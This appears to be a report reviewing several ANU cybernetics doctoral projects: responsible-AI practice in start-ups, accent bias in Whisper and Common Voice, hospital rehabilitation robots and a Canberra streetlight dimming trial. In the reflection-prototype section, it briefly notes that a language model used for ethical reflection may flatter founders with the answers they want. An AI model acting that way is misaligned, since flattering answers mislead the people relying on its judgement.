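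The hurdle is also largely untested. In June 2026 all of the platform's AI and automation features ran on fixed rules, and SmartyGrants expected to release its first feature based on a large language model by early 2027. CLASSIEfier matches keywords and doesn't use machine learning. It was a fair first test because a keyword matcher can mislabel people, but its developers can trace every mistake to a rule, which they usually can't do with a language model.

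### Habits of reflection

The third prototype is meant to keep people's attention on their pledges after the initial enthusiasm fades. *Dignity-centred reflective practice for responsible action in technology startups* (Ruster, 2023) presented an early version for entrepreneurs who wanted to be responsible but didn't know where to begin. Ruster tried several formats. In some she prompted the reflection herself, and in others practitioners used large language models to help them reflect while designing a product or writing its code.

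Programmers can consult a language model while they are making a decision, and they can keep using it after the researcher has left. Its answers may also be too agreeable. A founder who wants to hear that a feature fits the company's values can probably phrase the question to get that answer. Of the three prototypes, this one has the least published evidence to support it.

### Barriers that small firms partly avoid

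The 2025 conference paper reviews other people's research and identifies four common barriers to responsible AI. Some developers think their tools are neutral and feel no responsibility for how others use them. Others see a problem but lack the power to act, perhaps because their visa depends on their job. Work on AI is split among so many people that each can assume the harm is someone else's responsibility. Finally, the organisation's culture may reward speed and growth over care.

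Ruster compares these barriers with the usual technical remedies, such as software that checks a dataset for bias. She uses a framework with four places to intervene in a system: its purpose, its rules and incentives, its processes, and the settings of its algorithms. The barriers occur in all four, but technical remedies mostly address only the last two. She therefore wants organisations to change their cultures and structures as well as their software.

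The organisations in the thesis probably faced lower barriers than most. The founder of a four-person company can change the product without risking their job, and everybody knows who wrote which part. Their commitment to responsible practice had also solved part of the cultural problem. The division of work is still a problem even for them if they build on another company's model. The University of Notre Dame Australia's *Dr Lorenn Ruster* lists a 2023 talk about a start-up making "GPT-powered products". Such a start-up has little influence over how OpenAI trains GPT.

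The same problem affects Ruster's most provocative argument. People who study responsible AI often describe a gap between principles and practice, and offer toolkits and guidelines as bridges across it. Ruster wrote *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) with Jenny Davis, another of Ruster's supervisors, who developed the account of affordances that Cooper used. The paper argues that the bridge metaphor is misleading, because a bridge joins two separate, fixed places by a straight route. In three start-ups, the researchers found that principles and practices were mixed together, developed in no set order and changed as the organisations' values changed. In the thesis, Ruster suggests a hive or a jazz duet as a better metaphor.

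That seems right for a start-up where the same few people write the principles and the code, but it is less convincing for a corporation with separate ethics and engineering teams. Ruster's own review cites a study of large American companies in 1994. Most had ethics policies, but they varied widely in whether they put them into practice, and "gap" is a reasonable word for that difference between policy and practice.

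In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) also reject the usual account. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking, and think apparent gaps arise because people's institutions and professions lead them to recognise some issues as ethical problems and miss others. This suggests that Ruster and Davis's doubts apply beyond start-ups, but also that institutions can stop people from putting principles into practice, even if toolkits are the wrong remedy.

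### Whether it helps the people affected

The published work gives good evidence that small organisations can use these methods and find them worthwhile. Our Community's team reported that the lens gave them a shared language, a record of their decisions, and ideas they hadn't considered. They were still using it in 2026, about five years after they first tried it. Such long use is unusual for an ethics framework, and it makes it unlikely that the team was only being polite to a visiting researcher.

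It's much less clear what would happen elsewhere. Ruster worked with organisations that already wanted to be responsible, and she took part in the changes she was studying. A company that cares less, or has nobody like Ruster to help, might fill in the same forms and change nothing. A useful next test would be to give the materials to several companies without her and see which ones still use them a year later.

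In the conference paper, Ruster quotes an earlier finding that there was "little evidence" that tools for putting AI ethics into practice made algorithmic systems easier to govern. The same doubt applies to her own prototypes. They may not make users better off, because a team can have excellent discussions and still release a product that its users find humiliating.

*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) criticises the concept because people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly, and because it often stands in for more concrete values such as equality or autonomy. The Dignity Lens partly avoids this criticism because it names ten elements of dignity, but a team could then discuss those elements without using the word "dignity".

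In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) reply that no single element can replace dignity, just as income alone can't stand in for social class. This is a decent argument for considering the elements together. They also appeal to W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that whatever regulates a complex system needs a range of responses to match it. That argument is weaker, because a vague concept can seem to cover every situation without helping anyone choose a response.

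Lamberton and colleagues treat the data science team's continued use of the lens as evidence that it is meaningful. But they also warn that designers can try to show respect without users feeling respected. The team's use of the lens is therefore evidence only about the designers. Lamberton and colleagues cite an existing five-question survey that measures whether people feel their dignity is respected. SmartyGrants could give that survey to two groups of applicants, only one of which uses a feature changed after a Dignity Lens review.

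In the thesis abstract, Ruster says the research "researches into being" new practices and so broadens what is possible, which is a more modest claim than one about users. She also concedes that how to do responsible AI is "far from settled". The work succeeds by that standard, because a start-up of three or four people wrote pledges it thought it could keep, and a busy data team made time to consider dignity alongside its bug reports.

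### Since graduating

Ruster now holds research fellowships at ANU's Complexity Leadership Lab and at the University of Notre Dame Australia, and advises organisations on responsible AI. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation chose her as one of its five humanities research voices for 2026.

She has also begun to study a much larger company, OpenAI. With Coggins, Saeri and others, she wrote a 2026 conference paper that uses affordances to analyse OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models.

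## Speech recognition, hospital robots and streetlights: three studies of systems in use

Ruster worked mostly with people who were still designing a product. Kathy Reid, Amir Asadi and Danny Bettay studied technologies already in use: speech recognition software, robots in hospitals and the streetlights on a main road in Canberra.

### Kathy Reid: whose speech the software gets wrong

In August 2021, during Canberra's second COVID-19 lockdown, the territory's chief minister, Andrew Barr, thanked residents at a press conference by saying "Good job, Canberrans". The live captions read "Good job, Ken Behrens". The name, which belongs to a wildlife photographer in Madagascar, soon appeared on road signs and bumper stickers all over Canberra.

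Engineers usually measure such mistakes by word error rate. They add up the words the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions), then divide the total by the number of words the person spoke. Barr spoke three words, and the software replaced "Canberrans" with "Ken" and added "Behrens". Those two errors give a rate of 67 percent. In a 30-word sentence, they would give a rate of about 7 percent.

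Word error rate also does not account for meaning. In *Recording and transcript*, a lecture at State Library Victoria, Reid (2026) said that OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, had long transcribed "Eora nation", the name of an Aboriginal nation in Sydney, as "urination". This is one substitution and one deletion, so it raises the word error rate as much as two harmless errors would.

Reid was in the 2020 pilot cohort. She had worked for a voice assistant company, where the assistant often didn't activate when she spoke to it. She believed this was because the training data came from men with deeper voices and a particular accent, and she wanted to know why speech technology works for some communities and not others.

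*Ken Behrens* (2022), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, explains the caption with what it calls "informed speculation". Speech recognisers generally have an acoustic model, which predicts letters from sounds, and a language model, which predicts words from those letters. If Americans supplied most of the training recordings, the acoustic model would be better at recognising "can-BEH-ra" than the local "CAN-bra". The language model would have learned "Canberra" from news articles and Wikipedia, but "Canberrans" is much rarer, so the photographer's name may have been the more likely guess.

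A developer who wants to prevent such errors has to find out who is speaking in the training data. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) examined how easy that is. They approached 32 people who worked with voice data or something close to it, and interviewed the 13 who agreed. Five lived in the United States, three in Australia and one in each of five other countries. The researchers sorted them into four roles named after ways of getting food. Chefs make a dataset to a specification, diners order one from a company, scavengers look for free ones, and hoarders keep recordings in case they become useful. The word "scavengers" came from an open-source developer who couldn't pay "tens of thousands of dollars" for data.

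Reid and Williams then checked the documentation of nine voice datasets against a list of 41 items. Eight recorded the speakers' gender, but only two recorded their accents. One interviewee had used a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and noticing that all the voices were North American. Listening isn't very practical for large datasets, since 100,000 hours of speech would take one person more than 11 years without a break.

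They propose a standard format for documentation, shared categories for things like accent, and rules that would require people to describe a dataset before uploading it. They also want software that can estimate speakers' age, gender and accent when a dataset lacks this information. They acknowledge that this last proposal is risky, because police could use an accent classifier to profile people. In an interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, Reid imagined a government call centre that detected callers' accents and made assumptions about their education. A researcher could limit that risk by labelling recordings without releasing the classifier, but others could still train their own on the labelled recordings.

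Thirteen interviews and nine public datasets are a small sample, and companies may document their private datasets differently. The researchers planned a questionnaire to check the findings with more people.

Even when a dataset does record accents, the labels may be too broad to help. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, studied the English part of Common Voice, a collection of recordings that volunteers make for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Until mid-2022, volunteers could only pick their accent from a list. Mozilla then let them describe it in their own words, and one wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". (RP, or Received Pronunciation, is the traditional prestige accent of England.)

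In 14,822 accent entries, the researchers merged different wordings of the same accent and split entries that combined accents. This left 164 accents, of which only 16 had been on Mozilla's list. About two thirds referred to a place. Others described the strength of an accent, the speaker's first language or the quality of the voice. In her 2026 lecture, Reid gave a total of about 285.

The detailed labels also have a drawback, because few people share each one. Seventeen speakers called their accent Midwestern United States, two chose London and one chose Sydney. If a recogniser does badly on two Londoners, the cause could be their accent, their microphones or mumbling. A broad label such as "Australian" provides enough speakers for a test but groups recent migrants with fifth-generation farmers. Developers probably need both types of label, using broad groups to measure error rates and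 detailed descriptions to check who is in each group.

Reid used the labels to test Whisper, which OpenAI had released in 2022 with results for different languages but not for different accents of English. She found that it did well on Australian accents and even better on New Zealand ones, but badly on Scottish and many Asian accents. In March 2026 she said it "fails abysmally" on Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai accents. Her public accounts give neither error rates nor the version of Whisper she tested, so they show roughly how the accents rank but not how large the differences are. Her findings may not apply to the newest recognisers of late 2026.

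Other tests have had broadly similar results. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* found that Whisper recognised American English better than British or Australian English, and native accents better than non-native ones. It also did better on speech read aloud than on conversation. Reid's recordings were all of people reading sentences, so the same speakers might get worse results in conversation.

Newer systems haven't reliably closed the accuracy gap between accents. Researchers are still collecting recordings to test them, sometimes from very few people. *PAREDA* (2026) has three speakers, all of whom work or study in language technology. One has an Australian accent, one an Indian accent and one a northern Chinese accent, so it's impossible to tell whether the accent or the person caused an error.

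Reid suspects that Whisper's training data contained little Scottish or Asian-accented English, but she can't check because OpenAI hasn't said where the data came from. Her main remedy is a documentation standard, which helps outsiders only if companies publish the documentation. For now, the accent labels may be more useful, because anyone can use them to test a model whose training data is secret. Developers can also train Whisper further on local speech, the subject of Reid's *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets* (2026).

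Reid told State Library Victoria that young people and men supply most of the recordings in most Common Voice languages. Catalan is an exception, with older speakers and a better balance of men and women. She connects this with the Catalan independence movement and the past suppression of the language.

Reid (2026) announced on social media that she had defended her thesis in the last week of January 2026 and had only minor corrections left. By March she described the PhD as recently completed. She is now head of applied AI and machine learning at the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where people can share data and be paid for it. She therefore has a professional interest in well-documented data, although her research partnership with Mozilla did not fund the documentation study.

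### Amir Asadi: robots and the patients who don't use them

Before his PhD, Amir Asadi helped develop an exoskeleton, a wearable robot meant to help people with spinal cord injuries walk again. He told the ANU School of Cybernetics that the machine was difficult to build, but fitting it into healthcare was the main challenge. Patients and physiotherapists had to trust it, and the clinic had to find space and time for it. His engineering degrees hadn't prepared him for this, so he took the school's master's degree in 2020 and began his PhD in July 2021.

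His thesis is about robots that share a space and a goal with healthcare staff, such as a machine that assists a physiotherapist. He wanted to help developers anticipate problems that they wouldn't find by testing the robot in a laboratory. Australian Cobotics Centre's *A Socio-Technical Approach to Healthcare Technology Development and Implementation* describes the aim as finding out what helps or hinders these technologies and turning the answers into practical guidelines. ("Cobotics" means collaborative robotics.)

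Asadi first interviewed experts who develop healthcare robots, use them at work or regulate them. He then carried out a quantitative study of the factors that affect whether people accept a robot, including trust, risk and performance expectancy (how much someone expects a tool to help them do their job). These factors can conflict. For example, a physiotherapist may expect a walking robot to speed up a patient's recovery but refuse to use it because the patient might fall.

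High acceptance doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because a robot can affect people who never use it. In one of Asadi's case studies, a hospital's rehabilitation robot helped the patients who trained with it but needed so much staff time that other patients got less therapy.

In a hypothetical ward with 12 patients and 12 hours of physiotherapy a day, each patient gets an hour. The hospital buys a robot for four of them. Each robot session takes 90 minutes of a physiotherapist's time, because someone has to fit the straps, adjust the settings and watch for problems. The four sessions take six hours, leaving 45 minutes for each of the other eight patients. Even if the robot worked perfectly and everyone who used it was delighted, those eight would lose a quarter of their therapy.

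The usual way of testing a treatment, comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't, would make the robot look better than it was on this ward, because the other patients would be getting less therapy than before. A fairer study would compare whole wards with and without the robot, or record every patient's progress before and after it arrived.

The hospital might still be right to keep the robot if its users gained more than the others lost, or it could hire another physiotherapist. But it can't decide sensibly if it measures only the effects on the robot's users.

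Asadi's framework, Sociotechnical Engineering for Effective Robotics in Healthcare (STEER-H), is meant to help developers notice such effects earlier. It has three layers:

- stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses the technology or feels its effects
- institutional conditions, which shape how the technology fits into a particular healthcare setting
- the wider ecosystem, whose forces influence whether the technology gets developed, adopted and kept going

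On the imaginary ward, the stakeholders would include the eight patients without the robot, whom a developer would miss by interviewing only users. The institutional conditions would include the staff roster and any rule that a physiotherapist must stay in the room. The ecosystem would include the hospital's funders. If they paid for robots but not for extra staff, the hospital would have a reason to buy the machine but no easy way to replace the lost staff hours. The layers affect each other, so a developer who made the straps quicker to fasten might help those eight patients more than one who improved the robot's walking program.

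The framework's name deliberately refers to cybernetics. On the ward, the amount of therapy each patient receives would be useful feedback, and a hospital probably already has most of this information in its appointment records.

STEER-H seems a sensible list of places to look for problems, but developers still have to decide how to handle conflicts between the people it lists. Asadi's case study supports the claim that robots can have unexpected effects on other patients, but it covers only one hospital, so it can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that a developer using STEER-H would have predicted the problem. Researchers could test that by giving the framework to some development teams but not others, asking all of them to predict what would go wrong in a hospital, and checking their predictions a year after the robot arrived.

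ANU lists a paper on the effects of rehabilitation robots in clinics, which Asadi and four colleagues presented at a leading human–robot interaction conference in March 2025. Asadi won the conference's award for best late-breaking report. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre's *Amir Asadi*, Reid's co-author Elizabeth Williams was his main supervisor, and his other supervisors came from the University of Canberra and Queensland University of Technology. He has finished the PhD and returned to developing healthcare technology.

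### Danny Bettay: how much light a road needs

Danny Bettay, another member of the 2020 pilot, trained as an architect. He first planned to study smart cities, which use sensors and software to manage services such as traffic. That proved impractical, and a supervisor suggested he return to light, the subject of an essay he had written as an undergraduate. His thesis has the same title as the essay, *Borrowed Light*, and is about how different parts of a city use, value and understand light.

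Streetlights suit the question because many can now carry cameras and sensors for traffic, air quality and weather. Bettay told the ANU School of Cybernetics that cities should treat streetlights as critical infrastructure, partly because someone could misuse the data they collect.

During his PhD he did an internship at Omexom, the company that manages streetlights for the government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra. The team ran a trial with about 100 streetlights on Athllon Drive, a busy main road. Sensors on the lights measured how often vehicles used the road, and the team used the results to choose when to dim the lights. From about 11 p.m. until 4 or 5 a.m., the lights ran at 70 percent of maximum output.

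Bettay reports that after a year the trial had cut energy use by 15 percent, light pollution by 20 percent and carbon emissions by about 7.83 tonnes. The energy figure is about what one would expect, since dimming a light by 30 percent for six hours of a twelve-hour night saves 15 percent if the light uses power in proportion to its brightness. The carbon figure is about 78 kilograms per light. It depends on how the team counted emissions from electricity, because the ACT Government has contracts with wind and solar farms that are meant to match the territory's whole electricity use.

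The team chose quiet hours for safety, but one year of data from one road is too little to detect a small change in the number of crashes. The automation was also fairly modest, since people used traffic data to pick the hours and a simple timer could then have dimmed the lights. A system that brightened the road whenever a car approached might save more energy, but it would also have to detect cyclists and pedestrians.

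The ACT Government agreed to a larger trial. Bettay proposed a workshop instead, because he and Omexom didn't think they should design the trial alone. In December 2023 they brought together a minister, senior local and federal government officials, streetlight manufacturers, biologists, ecologists, sociologists and people who had written the national guidelines on light pollution. The participants were supposed to draft a planning scheme for streetlights.

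They didn't get that far. Many had never discussed streetlights with people from so many other fields, and they spent the day comparing risks and questioning one another's assumptions. Bettay concluded that Canberra wasn't ready to write a policy and began developing a maturity model, which usually describes the stages through which an organisation improves at something. His model is meant to help companies, developers and governments consider the economic, ecological, biological, social and technical effects of artificial light before they decide what to install. The effects will differ from city to city, so he wants the method to work in many places without prescribing the same lights everywhere.

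The model is also meant to make people consider ecology separately from broader environmental goals. Governments often combine the two and then measure carbon emissions, energy use and light pollution. For example, a council can reduce skyglow, the brightness that city lights give to the night sky, by fitting streetlights with shields that direct the light downwards. Astronomers will see more stars, but more light will fall on the ground, where it can affect roadside plants and animals. The council's skyglow figures would improve even if the roadside became worse for insects.

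Bettay is right that such a council would be measuring too little, but postponing the larger trial may not have been the right response. Dimming is easy to reverse, and ecologists could have counted insects under dimmed and undimmed lights while engineers measured the electricity. That would have given the workshop's participants some local evidence to discuss. The workshop showed that they needed to talk to each other, but the maturity model has yet to be shown to improve lighting decisions, for instance by changing what a council installs.

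Bettay says that he began with technology, AI and cyber-physical systems, and that streetlights led him towards values and the subject of darkness. He now wants to help "systems that can't speak for themselves", by which he means ecological ones. Michael Rosetta of Omexom raised the question of whether people light a place because they need to or just because they can, which a better sensor can't answer.

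Bettay was still a PhD candidate in May 2026. He hopes to work on government policy for technology or infrastructure after his PhD. He is a Pacific Islander and is also trying to work with Pacific Island communities so that they can judge for themselves which new technologies to adopt.
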